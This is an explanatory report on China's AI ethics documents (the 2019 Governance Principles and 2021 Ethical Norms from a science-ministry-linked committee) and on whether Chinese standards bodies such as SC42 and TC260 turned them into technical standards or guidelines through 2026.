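# China's AI Standards Bodies and the Science Ministry Committee's AI Ethics Norms

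## The ministry's committee and the bodies that write AI standards

In June 2019 and September 2021, an expert committee linked to China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) published two short documents on how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. The first sets out eight principles for "responsible AI" (the Governance Principles), and the second is a 25-article code of ethics (the Ethical Norms). Other bodies write China's technical standards for AI, which are agreed written specifications, for instance of how to test a model or grade its risks. The groups that draft national standards work under the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). The most important of them for AI has its secretariat in an institute of a different ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Whether the committee's ethics became standards therefore depends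 partly on who these bodies are and on what counts as a standard in China.

### From the 2017 plan to the committee

The committee has its origins in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued on 20 July 2017. DigiChina published the plan in English as *Full Translation* (2017). The plan drew attention abroad for aiming to make China a leader in a range of AI fields by 2030. Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018) pointed out in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* that its plans for governance also mattered.

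MOST took the lead in carrying out the plan. At a kick-off meeting on 15 November 2017, the government created a Promotion Office with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions, and a Strategic Advisory Committee of 27 academics and business people. *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering as the committee's head. Xue Lan, a public-policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was an ordinary member.

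Xue went on to chair the new governance committee. In announcing its first document, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the committee said it originated with the Promotion Office, which wanted more research on the legal, ethical and social problems of AI and a larger role for China in global governance. English accounts tend to credit MOST directly with creating the committee, and they give different months for its creation. Liu's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019) gives February 2019, while New America's *Translation* (2019) gives March. The earlier date fits with the Promotion Office's yearly work conference on 15 February, though CSET's account of that meeting does not mention the committee.

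New America listed seven members: Xue, Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of the facial-recognition company Megvii. *New principles in place for future AI growth* (Zhang, 2019) described them as experts from universities and research institutions, which leaves out the two companies. None of the listed employers was a ministry, SAC or a standards institute. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor outside the committee, reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting, and the committee collected suggestions online before it finalized the principles.

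According to Xue, the committee's job was to research policy recommendations and find areas for international cooperation, which is an advisory role. The published descriptions of its role don't mention a power to make regulations, punish companies or approve standards. They don't list the powers it lacked either, so the conclusion that it had no such powers rests partly on how it behaved. It issued both documents under its own name, not as ministerial orders. A year after the principles came out, Dou (2020), in *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*, reported that Xue judged their success by the number of AI companies that had written internal policies based on them. In the same interview, Xue urged companies to collect less data, which he apparently had no power to order.

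Some accounts overstate the committee's standing. Liu called it "the AI branch of the Chinese government". Xu (2023) listed the Ethical Norms under laws and regulations and named MOST as their author in *China AI Laws and Regulations, policies and Standards 2023*, a presentation for SESEC, a European-funded project that follows Chinese standardisation. MOST published the text on its website, but its notice, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), credits the committee.

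The Ethical Norms, dated 25 September 2021, are also the committee's latest known publication. It is unclear whether the committee is still active. No source shows a meeting or a new document after that date, and none reports that the government dissolved it. Xue's undated biography at Schwarzman College, the Tsinghua college of which he is dean, lists him as the committee's director. Zeng's entry in BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups* gives his membership as "2019-", with no end date, in a list that also includes a post he took up in 2024. A July 2026 television profile, 看看新闻Knews' *世界人工智能大会，将给世界带来什么？*, credits Xue as a core designer of China's AI ethics norms but gives only his Tsinghua posts. The byline of his October 2026 newspaper article, *推动全球人工智能治理制度构建*, also gives only those posts. These omissions are weak evidence, because bylines rarely list every post an author holds. The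 committee may well still exist formally without publishing anything, but that is a guess.

### The standards bodies

SAC belongs to the State Administration for Market Regulation, a ministry-level agency under the State Council. SAC approves national standards and oversees the numbered technical committees that draft them. The main drafting body for AI is SAC/TC28/SC42 (SC42), the AI subcommittee of the national committee for information technology standards. It takes its number from its international counterpart, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its remit includes basic terminology, risk management, trustworthiness and governance.

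The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs SC42's secretariat. CSET's notes to its translation of CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018) describe the institute as a think tank subordinate to MIIT. SC42 therefore has a parent body in the standards administration and a secretariat under the industry ministry, and neither is part of MOST.

SC42's working groups draft the standards. SC42 held its first plenary meeting on 6 August 2020, more than a year after the Governance Principles came out, and set up a group for basic standards that day. CESI leads that group, with deputies from Tsinghua and the telecoms company ZTE, according to SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Basic Standards Working Group*. Xu counted eight early groups, on subjects such as chips, computer vision and automated driving, and five that SC42 added in 2023, including one for humanoid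 robots and one for electric power. None has ethics in its title, and the closest is the trustworthiness group, which works on how to test and evaluate an AI system's hardware, data and algorithms.

SC42's work has since grown in scale. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) describes a three-day gathering in December 2025 with over 400 participants and 12 working-group meetings. It names four policy documents that guide SC42's work, chiefly MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). Neither the Governance Principles nor the Ethical Norms is among the four, so SC42 does not take its programme from them, though they could still have shaped a particular standard.

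SAC/TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, covers AI safety and security. Xu found that it bases its work mainly on Chinese needs and rarely adopts international standards, whereas SC42 drafts national, international and association standards in parallel. TC260 also issues its own guidance documents, without first having to make them national standards.

In December 2024, MIIT announced an AI standards committee of its own, with 41 members, including people from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, as TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) reported. The committee writes standards for the industry that MIIT oversees, not national ones. MIIT's founding plan put the secretariat at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute already active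 in standards for trustworthy AI, and listed the ethics of technology among the subjects on which the committee should write standards. A standard on AI ethics could therefore now come from MIIT's committee as well as from SC42.

The National AI Standardization General Group (the General Group), which SAC founded on 18 January 2018, divides the work among the several drafting bodies. The fullest account of its start is *National Artificial Intelligence Standardization Overall Group established to promote AI standardization process* (2019), a rough translation of a report from the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, so its details need some caution. CSET's notes to a later white paper by CESI (2021) confirm the year and the founder. According to the newspaper, Zhao Bo, the head of CESI, led the General Group, with deputies from Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking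 University and elsewhere, and Pan Yunhe led a separate group of expert advisers. No full list of members has been found.

The General Group plans the system of AI standards, coordinates the content of national standards and decides who is responsible for each. It works closely with SC42. By July 2025 the two had identified 280 finished or planned standards for the national framework. By December the total was 344, made up of 136 national standards and 208 for particular sectors.

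### Links between the two sides

Pan Yunhe is the clearest personal link. He headed the Strategic Advisory Committee that MOST announced in 2017, and two months later he took charge of the General Group's advisers, which made him the senior adviser on AI standards. Xue, who later chaired the ethics committee, also sat on the Strategic Advisory Committee. Pan and Xue were therefore on the same body before either document existed, but this does not show that they discussed standards for ethics there.

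There is a firmer institutional link on paper. MOST, the ministry behind the committee, co-wrote the *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020) with the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), MIIT and others. This was the plan for AI standards that came before MIIT's, so the ministry helped decide which standards China should write. Article 2 of the committee's Ethical Norms also counts making and implementing technical standards among the "management activities" to which the code applies.

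Other connections are looser. Both the committee and the General Group's leadership included people from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, became deputy leader of SC42's group for basic standards. But these institutions are large, and two bodies could draw people from the same one without having a member in common. No source reports that the committee met jointly with SC42, TC260 or the General Group, or that MOST had a seat in the General Group.

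When the General Group began work in January 2018, Zhao described a system of AI standards in six parts, one of which, "safety/ethical standards", would run through all the others. Wu Wenjun, a deputy head of the group, named ethical standards as one of its main concerns. The committee did not exist for another year, so it cannot have given the standards bodies the idea of covering ethics and could only have influenced what their ethical standards contained.

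### What counts as a standard

Chinese bodies publish many kinds of documents on AI, and English reports sometimes call all of them standards. The documents differ in who issues them and whether anyone has to comply.

| Document | Issued by | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standard, GB | The state, at national level | Mandatory | None yet among the SC42 projects in SESEC's report |
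| National standard, GB/T | The state, at national level | Voluntary | GB/T 46347-2025, on assessing the capability to manage AI risk |
| National technical guidance, GB/Z | The state, at national level | Guidance, often for immature technology | Drafts on how AI agents connect to one another |
| Sector standard | A ministry, for its own industry | Usually voluntary | MIIT projects on simulation tests for driverless delivery vehicles |
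| Group (association) standard | An association | Voluntary | T/CESA 1230-2022, on industrial visual inspection |
| Practice guideline | A technical committee such as TC260 | Reference only | TC260 guidance on generative AI |
| White paper | An institute such as CESI | None; research and proposals | CESI's 2018 survey of AI standardisation |

A document can start at one level and later move to a higher one. Xu found that SC42 uses association standards to test and improve a text before it becomes a national standard. For example, SESEC reports that a model for assessing how far a company has adopted AI came out as an association standard in January 2025, and that a project to write a national standard on the same subject began that October. Experts at the December 2025 meeting expected that some GB/Z documents could become voluntary or even mandatory standards after companies had tried them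 out.

The project lists of SC42 and TC260 show roughly how a proposal becomes a national standard. An organisation proposes a project. If the proposal is approved, the project gets a plan number containing a T for a future GB/T or a Z for a future GB/Z. A working group writes a draft, sends it out for comment, and revises it. The technical committee then reviews the revised draft. After final approval, the state publishes the text with a standard number.

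In November 2023 Xu listed three standards for large AI models as projects still to be set up, covering general requirements, evaluation methods and the maturity of services. They did not come out until 2025, as the three parts of GB/T 45288.

For part of the Ethical Norms to become a national standard, somebody would have to propose a project on its subject and get it approved. A drafting group, most likely in SC42 or TC260, would have to turn a general duty such as protecting privacy into requirements specific enough to check. The text would then have to go through comment and review and receive final approval. A white paper that quotes the norms falls well short of this, as does a practice guideline.

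However, a document's formal rank is a poor guide to its practical influence. In 2023, TC260 was preparing a document on basic security requirements for generative AI services. Xu listed it as a technical document, not a national standard. But it was meant to support the filing that new government rules required of such services, so providers that had to file had good reason to read it closely.

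## What the 2019 principles and the 2021 norms say

The committee said in its announcement that drafting the Governance Principles was its main task for 2019. It described the principles as a framework and a guide to action, and hoped they would help China balance AI development with governance. Zhang presented them as a framework for scientists and lawmakers, but the preamble addresses everyone involved in developing AI. The text is about two pages long.

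### The eight Governance Principles

Principle 1, harmony and friendliness, gives the overall aim. AI should improve human well-being, conform to human values and respect human rights, and nobody should abuse it. Principle 2, fairness and justice, calls for equal opportunity and an end to bias and discrimination at every stage, from collecting data to using the product. Under Principle 3, inclusivity and sharing, AI should save resources, narrow the gaps between regions and help disadvantaged groups adapt, and nobody should monopolize data or platforms.

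Principle 4, respect for privacy, gives people a right to know and a right to choose, and calls for better ways to withdraw permission to use personal data. Under Principle 5, security and controllability, AI systems should become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, so that people can gradually audit, supervise, trace and trust them. It also calls for more robust systems and the capacity to assess their safety.

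Under Principle 6, shared responsibility, developers, users and others should follow laws, ethics and standards and warn people about possible risks, and there should be a system for holding them to account. Principle 7, open collaboration, encourages work across disciplines and borders towards an international governance framework and standards with broad support. Principle 8, agile governance, means finding and fixing risks promptly while AI continues to develop. It also calls for continuing research on the risks of more advanced future AI.

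Most of these goals are not assigned to anyone in particular. If a hiring tool discriminates, for instance, Principle 2 does not specify whether the people who collected the data, the company that sold the tool or the employer should correct it.

### How the Ethical Norms divide the work

The Ethical Norms partly address this problem. In the preamble, the committee said it wanted to refine the Governance Principles and put them into practice, and it did so mainly by assigning duties by activity. Article 2 defines four kinds of activity. Management includes planning, making policy and supervision; research and development (R&D) runs from basic science to products; supply covers production, operation and sales; and use includes buying and consuming. The Norms therefore apply to ministries and ordinary customers as well as to companies.

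AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, provides all 25 articles in English in its entry *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021). AGORA lists the document as proposed but not enacted, although Article 25 put it into effect on the day of publication. AGORA also describes it as applying mainly to the private sector, which is hard to reconcile with Article 2.

Article 3 sets out six basic norms for all four activities: improve human well-being, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and improve ethical literacy. The first five largely follow the 2019 principles. Ethical literacy is new as a heading, and under it people should learn about AI ethics and neither understate nor exaggerate the risks. Articles 5 to 22 contain the 18 specific requirements.

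| Activity | Article | What the committee asks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 5. Agile governance | Keep improving governance, stay realistic and don't chase quick results |
| Management | 6. Setting an example | Follow laws, policies and standards; build ethics into management |
| Management | 7. Proper use of power | Define the limits of official powers; respect privacy, freedom and dignity |
| Management | 8. Risk prevention | Monitor and assess risks; set up early warning |
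| Management | 9. Openness | Consider all stakeholders; promote widely accepted frameworks and standards |
| R&D | 10. Self-discipline | Review one's own work; do no unethical research |
| R&D | 11. Data quality | Follow data laws and standards; make data complete, timely, consistent and accurate |
| R&D | 12. Security and transparency | Make algorithms more transparent and systems more resilient |
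| R&D | 13. Bias | Strengthen ethics review of data collection and algorithms; avoid bias |
| Supply | 14. Market rules | Don't use data or platform monopolies to disrupt competition |
| Supply | 15. Quality control | Monitor quality; sell nothing that falls short of quality standards |
| Supply | 16. Users' rights | Tell users when a product contains AI and what its limits are; give them an easy way out |
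| Supply | 17. Emergencies | Prepare emergency and compensation plans; respond to feedback |
| Use | 18. Good use | Assess products before using them |
| Use | 19. Misuse | Know the limits of a product; respect people's right not to use AI |
| Use | 20. Malicious use | Don't use AI that breaks laws, ethics or standards, or use it to endanger national security |
| Use | 21. Feedback | Report security flaws and gaps in regulation |
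| Use | 22. Skills | Learn to operate and maintain AI and to handle emergencies |

The biggest addition in the 2021 norms concerns control. Under the 2019 principles, engineers should make AI systems controllable. Article 3 of the norms also gives people the power to refuse AI services, and to leave an interaction with AI or stop an AI system at any time. The Chinese text requires that AI always remain under "human control"; AGORA's translation adds the word "meaningful".

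It is less clear who may stop a system, because the article gives that power to "humans" in general and doesn't distinguish, for example, a passenger on a driverless bus from the company that runs it. Article 16 turns the right to leave into a duty for suppliers to offer a simple way to opt out of AI. The closest match for the right to stop is in Article 17, which requires suppliers to be ready to help "relevant" parties intervene in a system lawfully but does not give every user a way to stop it.

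The 2021 norms also add practical provisions on telling users that a product uses AI, on compensation, and on alternatives for vulnerable people who can't use an AI service. The 2019 principles asked for warnings about risk but covered none of these. Article 3 of the norms also makes humans ultimately responsible, which rules out blaming the machine.

The committee also dropped the goal of narrowing regional gaps and the call for research on more advanced AI. Under Article 8, managers should study the potential risks of AI's development, but the article doesn't mention future systems specifically.

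### How observers read the norms in 2021

The committee released the Ethical Norms at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, because Xue thought the news would spread best from there. Xue argued that if people ignored a new technology's small problems, these could build up until the whole of society opposed it. The norms were meant to give companies clear guidance and government departments something useful to work from. This suggests the committee was counting on publicity and persuasion.

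Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS, called the 2021 norms the government's first "specification" on AI ethics after only high-level principles, according to Shen's South China Morning Post article *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*. In her view, China was choosing a "heavy-handed model", in which the state tries to manage the long-term effects of AI on society, "from social alienation to existential risks".

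Arcesati was right that the norms were much more specific than the principles, and their scope is wide. But they don't mention existential risk, and the closest they come is the rule about human control. The introduction to CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), another English translation, notes that the document also has no enforcement procedure or punishments. Article 10 relies on developers to review themselves.

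For this reason Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, called the science ministry's approach the lightest of three then emerging in the Chinese government. The strongest came from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which had published thirty draft rules for recommendation algorithms in August 2021. Sheehan thought relying on companies to supervise themselves was out of step with China's increasingly hands-on technology policy, and that this mismatch could weaken the ministry's efforts. Arcesati was describing how much the state wanted to steer and Sheehan how it would get anyone to comply, so both could be right, though the text clearly supports Sheehan's view on compliance.

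Shen connected the norms with Beijing's campaign to rein in large technology companies. Article 14 fits that account, but Principle 3 had already opposed data and platform monopolies in 2019. The norms made the wording firmer, changing "avoid" to "must not".

Others doubted the government's sincerity. Three months before the norms came out, *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (MERICS, 2021) advised European policymakers to treat official Chinese rhetoric on AI ethics with great caution and to push back against China's use and export of AI for surveillance. Kaushik (2021), in *AI Ethics*, was mystified that a country with China's record would publish such a code, and called it loosely drafted, full of lofty ideals and very hard to carry out.

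Some of the supposed drafting errors are translation errors. Kaushik quotes the committee as telling managers to "rush for quick success", but in Article 5 the committee tells them not to. The phrase "inclusiveness and inclusiveness", criticized for repeating a word, translates two different Chinese terms, the first of which means roughly that everyone should benefit. But a better translation doesn't resolve Kaushik's main objection, that companies would struggle to know what many of the articles require of them.

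### What the norms say about standards

Six articles of the 2021 norms mention standards. Article 2 counts work on technical standards as a management activity, so Articles 5 to 9 apply to the people who draft standards. In principle, a working group in SC42 should therefore respond to public concerns about ethics and consider the interests of everyone affected. Under Article 9, managers should promote standards that have broad support. The wording closely follows Principle 7 but omits the word "international".

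In its remaining references to standards, the committee assumes that somebody else has written them. Managers should comply with AI standards (Article 6) and developers with data standards (Article 11). Suppliers must not sell products that fail quality standards (Article 15), and nobody may use AI that violates standards (Article 20). The committee names no standard in any of these articles and does not distinguish mandatory standards from voluntary ones, although China's Standardization Law does. Read literally, Article 15 would forbid the sale of a product that failed a voluntary quality standard. The committee probably meant whatever standards already applied to the product.

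No article in the norms requires anyone to write a standard. The closest is Article 24, which says government departments, companies, universities, associations and other bodies "may" draw up more specific ethical norms and related measures. That would allow a standards committee to act, but the article doesn't mention technical standards. Under Article 23, the Science Ministry committee interprets the norms and guides their implementation, so a standards body that built on them would be working from a text that another body had the right to interpret.

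### Why some reports call them "specifications"

Part of the confusion over whether the norms are a standard comes from the word *guifan* (规范) in their Chinese title. Here it means a norm of conduct, but it is also the usual word for a technical specification. Huang (2020), in *GB/T 1.1—2020 标准化工作导则 第1部分*, a set of training slides on the drafting rules for Chinese standards, explains that a technical *guifan* must state requirements for a product, process or service and describe how to verify that it meets them. Huang's examples include specifications for building go-kart tracks and for services at theme parks. The drafting rules also bar the word "standard" from a standard's title but allow *guifan* instead, so a reader used to Chinese standards could easily mistake the committee's title for the title of a standard.

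English translations differ. CSET and AGORA use "norms", while China Justice Observer's *China Issues Code of Ethics for New-Generation AI* (2021) uses "code". Shen translates the title as "Ethics Specifications", and Kaushik uses "code" for the whole document but "standards" and "specifications" for its chapters. In English, too, "specification" suggests something that people can check. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from Croatia's standards institute, defines a technical specification as a document that prescribes technical requirements, and says the document should, where appropriate, include a procedure for determining whether a product meets them.

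The same word is hard to translate in the 2019 text. Principle 4 calls for *guifan* on the handling of personal information. New America translated this as "standards", but *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an English version that China Daily published under the committee's name, uses "rules". The China Daily version also omits the reference to standards in Principle 7. Readers of the New America translation could therefore see a call for privacy standards that the committee may not have intended, and readers of the China Daily version could miss the committee's call for international standards.

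### Article 12 as a test case

Article 12 is probably the most technical of the 18 requirements, so it should be among the easiest to turn into a standard. Under it, developers should improve the transparency, explainability, understandability, reliability and controllability of algorithms, and strengthen the resilience, adaptability and resistance to interference of AI systems. They should also "gradually" make AI verifiable, auditable, supervisable, traceable, predictable and trustworthy. The article lists 14 qualities, several more than Principle 5, and the committee doesn't define any of them.

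To turn just one of these, resistance to interference, into a requirement, a drafting group would first need a scope, such as systems that read road signs from a car's camera. It would then need a metric, perhaps the share of signs the system identifies correctly when the images are blurred or noisy, and a threshold, say 95%. Finally, it would need a test method that specifies which images to use, how much noise to add and how many times to run the test. Two laboratories could then test the same system and expect to reach the same verdict.

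Article 12 supplies none of this. It covers the design, implementation and use of algorithms in general and doesn't distinguish between a film recommendation and a medical diagnosis. It sets no baseline for "improve" and no deadline for "gradually". A company whose system went from reading 40% of noisy signs to reading 50% could claim to have followed the article, while one whose system stayed at 99% would, strictly speaking, have improved nothing. The qualities can also conflict, since a system that adapts to new conditions may become harder to predict, and the article doesn't rank them.

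To become a requirement in a standard, Article 13, on bias, would need rewriting even before anyone chose a metric. According to Huang, drafters may use words such as "avoid" and "consider" in a recommendation but not in a requirement, and the article relies on both. The lack of penalties would not be an obstacle, because the drafting rules keep fines and legal liability out of standards.

Under these rules, a Chinese standard may cite only other standardisation documents as binding references, which excludes the Ethical Norms. Drafters can list other texts they consulted in an optional bibliography. A standard could therefore draw heavily on Article 12 without mentioning it, so a reader may find no citation that shows the committee's influence.

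## What the standards bodies planned and published on AI ethics

Chinese standards writers took up AI ethics before the committee existed. In 2018 CESI, the main standards institute, and more than 30 academic and industry organisations produced a white paper on AI standardisation. Ding (2018) translated its pages on safety, ethics and privacy in *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'*. These pages show what the institute thought about ethics at the time.

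### The 2018 white paper

The white paper begins with the difficulty of controlling AI. Nuclear technology needs heavy infrastructure, but skilled people can build AI anywhere with computers and an internet connection, and its spread is hard to track. Traditional controls would therefore not be enough, and regulators would also have to consider ethics.

The paper proposed two main principles. Under the principle of human interests, AI should benefit human welfare, respect human rights and avoid biased decisions. Its example was a university that trains an admissions system on its past decisions. If those decisions favoured men, the system could repeat the bias and make it worse with each round.

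Under the principle of liability, it should be clear who is responsible for what an AI system does, and there should be a system of compensation. This requires transparency, because nobody can assign blame for a decision without knowing how the system reached it. But the paper also called for letting companies keep their core parameters secret, and acknowledged that the industry had not yet found a balance between secrecy and transparency.

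The standards bodies went further on privacy than most short ethics codes do. They argued that consent was no longer enough, since AI can infer private facts from public data, or facts about one person from another person's data. They wanted standard procedures that designers could follow, and warned that officials, too, could misuse personal data.

Much of what the committee wrote in 2019, including on human well-being, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, was therefore already in a document from the standards bodies. A later standard that mentions these ideas did not necessarily take them from the committee. However, the earlier document also called for "people-oriented principles" as well as standards to protect users, and the committee later wrote such principles.

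### The 2020 plan

Ethics became part of the official plan for AI standards in August 2020, when the Standardization Administration of China and four other government bodies, including MOST, sorted the standards into eight classes, A to H. Class H, security and ethics, applies to all the others.

Security takes up most of class H, with six subdivisions and suggested subjects that include smart door locks and smart speakers. Ethics has no subdivisions and is the last of 63 rows in the plan's list of areas for new standards. The planners defined ethics standards as requirements arising from the effect of AI services on "traditional moral ethics and the legal order". They named healthcare, transport and emergency rescue as the main fields for research, along with unnamed "special industries". Only healthcare and emergency response are in the list of priorities.

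This is much narrower than the Governance Principles, under which fairness and privacy matter for every AI product. The plan doesn't explain the choice. One possible reason is that requirements are easier to write for a specific system, such as one that decides where to send an ambulance, than for AI in general.

The planners wanted preparatory research on more than 20 key standards by 2021, and ethics was one of three subjects they mentioned. This didn't commit anyone to drafting an ethics standard. For 2023, they listed data, algorithms, systems and services as priorities. The list was open-ended but didn't mention ethics.

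The plan names neither the Governance Principles nor the committee, although the principles were by then more than a year old and the committee's parent ministry helped write the plan. The planners were willing to cite policy documents, since they based their list of industries partly on the State Council's 2017 AI plan. They may have thought the principles too general to be useful, or not considered them a source for standards.

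### TC260's guideline of January 2021

On 5 January 2021 TC260 published a practice guideline on preventing the ethical risks of AI. SESEC saw this as a change because earlier Chinese AI standards work had dealt mainly with technology and its applications. TC260 listed risks to social values, individual rights and fairness, and the risk that nobody would know who was responsible. It also gave advice for research and development, design and manufacture, deployment, and use.

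Some of the advice was quite specific. According to the law firm Freshfields' *China “standardises” AI ethics*, TC260 recommended that organisations:

- document key decisions in development, such as the choice of datasets and algorithms;
- set up failsafe mechanisms, including ways for people to intervene, and review incidents afterwards;
- explain a system's functions, limits and risks to users accurately and completely;
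- avoid using AI as the sole basis for decisions in public services, finance, health, welfare and education;
- offer an alternative without AI in other fields, both to people who can't use the AI version and to those who don't want to;
- give users an easy way to complain.

An auditor could fairly easily check several of these, such as whether a bank keeps a record of the datasets it chose or whether a customer can reach a human. It is harder to judge whether an explanation of risks is complete, and the guideline had nothing like the detailed examples in British guidance on explaining AI decisions.

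Freshfields called the document a non-mandatory national standard, which overstates its rank. In the preface to a draft guideline on the safe use of AI, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), TC260 describes its practice guidelines as "standards-related technical documents" that its secretariat issues to publicise standards and offer practical guidance. The draft still refers readers to the 2021 guideline for ethics, so TC260 had evidently not abandoned it. However, TC260 hadn't made it a national standard.

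The guideline cites the OECD's AI principles and builds on a white paper on AI security standards that TC260 published in 2019. A two-minute summary by the law firm Freshfields doesn't mention the committee, but a summary that short could easily leave out a reference.

TC260's guideline and the committee's Ethical Norms both tell suppliers to explain the limits of their products, prepare for human intervention and respond to feedback, and both give people a way to avoid AI. TC260 published its guideline more than eight months earlier, so if either body borrowed these points from the other, it was the committee. It is possible that neither did, because Freshfields found similar concerns in earlier frameworks from Singapore, Hong Kong and the European Union.

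Freshfields also thought the guideline might be a first step towards enforceable rules. TC260's 2017 specification on personal information had been such a step, and by October 2020 it formed the basis of a draft law. Standards work on ethics progressed more slowly.

### The 2024 plan

The SC42 side published a guide to standardising the governance of AI ethics in 2023. Both of the science ministry committee's documents were available by then, so the guide was an obvious place to take up the Ethical Norms. It is unclear whether the drafters did so.

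MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and SAC issued the next general plan for AI standards, dated 5 June 2024. MOST, the committee's parent ministry, did not sign it and so no longer had a formal part in the main plan. MOST may not have signed because the plan, according to its title, covers standards for the AI "industry", which is MIIT's field, but the plan doesn't give a reason.

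Ethics nevertheless got a larger place than in 2020. The planners put it under governance, within a class for safety and governance, and wanted ethical requirements for the whole life cycle of AI. They dropped the special focus on healthcare and emergencies. They also listed the kinds of standard they had in mind:

| | 2020 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Did MOST sign? | Yes | No |
| Place of ethics | Its own heading beside security | Part of governance |
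| Scope | Mainly healthcare, transport and emergency rescue | The whole AI life cycle |
| Subjects for standards | Effects on morality and the legal order | Ethical risk assessment, fairness, explainability and ethics review |
| Names the committee or its documents? | No | No |

The subjects in the 2024 plan are much easier for a working group to draft standards on. A standard on fairness could specify which groups to compare and how large a difference in error rates to accept. A standard on ethics review could specify who sits on the review committee and what records it keeps. The plan also calls for evaluation methods, which the committee's norms lack.

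Fairness, explainability and ethics review also appear in the Ethical Norms, but the planners didn't cite the Norms. They said they were implementing the National Standardization Development Outline and the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 statement on how countries should govern AI. They set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 but didn't say how many should deal with ethics.

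### TC260-005, the 2026 guideline on ethics and safety

TC260 addressed ethics again in 2026 in TC260-005, the *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*. Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) dates the consultation notice to 17 April, which left nine days for comments. TC260 published the final version on 19 May at a conference in Nanning.

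Jiang and Shi (2026) reported in *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* that the drafters included Tsinghua University, CESI, Alibaba, Huawei and the AI company DeepSeek. CESI thus helped draft a document from the cybersecurity committee, as well as running SC42's secretariat. Xue, who chairs the ethics committee, works at Tsinghua, but that doesn't show that he or the committee took part.

TC260's own summary of the guideline is available in English as SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). It lists six kinds of risk:

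- people losing their dominant role over AI;
- disruption of public order;
- overreliance on AI and disconnection from other people;
- discrimination and social polarisation;
- harm to life, health, privacy and other basic rights;
- strain on the environment.

The draft had five main categories, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026). TC260 may have added a category after the consultation or only divided the same risks differently.

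The guideline has nine principles, which the official summary explains in a few words each:

| Principle | TC260's explanation |
|---|---|
| 1. Human well-being | Put people first and use AI for good |
| 2. Right to life | Life comes before everything else |
| 3. Fairness | Eliminate prejudice and discrimination |
| 4. Appropriate risk management | Prevent illegal activity and abuse |
| 5. Openness and transparency | Be clear and traceable |
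| 6. Privacy and security | Respect the boundaries of privacy |
| 7. Control and trustworthiness | Humans stay in control |
| 8. Agile co-governance | Govern together |
| 9. Inclusive and shared benefits | Reject monopolies |

TC260 says that everyone who works with AI applications should, at a minimum, keep them under human control, prevent the misuse of data, and pay attention to vulnerable groups. It calls for special care in life and health, social governance, news and information, knowledge production, and finance.

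The rest of the advice depends on a person's role. Developers should not pursue performance metrics alone, and should keep their applications transparent, controllable and traceable. Service providers should guarantee a right to opt out, collect no more data than they need and have a way to intervene in an emergency. Users should obey the law, protect themselves and use AI rationally.

The advice to users on emotional dependence is to treat AI as "a tool to assist real life" and not let it replace contact with other people. Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of CESI, also cited job losses and the question of who is responsible for decisions as reasons for the guideline. Jiang and Shi quote another passage on keeping "human judgment, supervision, intervention and correction" in key processes, so that AI doesn't take over too many decisions.

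Zhang Linghan, a law professor who serves on a United Nations advisory body on AI, said the guideline gave detailed ways to prevent ethical risks. Some of the advice to providers is detailed. An inspector could check whether an app has an opt-out button, but would struggle to check whether a developer had exercised "extreme caution". The official summary contains no thresholds or test methods.

TC260 presents the guideline as a "principle-based and reference technical document". SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) calls it a practice guideline that creates no new rules. The guideline draws on existing law and common industry practice, partly to help small companies avoid legal trouble, and TC260 plans to update it regularly. SESEC also found that the guideline puts the national interest and social order first, ahead of individual well-being,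 though this is not obvious from the list of principles.

TC260-005 has no known link to a government filing, unlike TC260's earlier security requirements for generative AI, so a company that ignored the guideline would mainly risk breaking the laws it is based on. The official summary doesn't mention the committee or its norms, but summaries often leave out references, so the guideline itself may still mention them.

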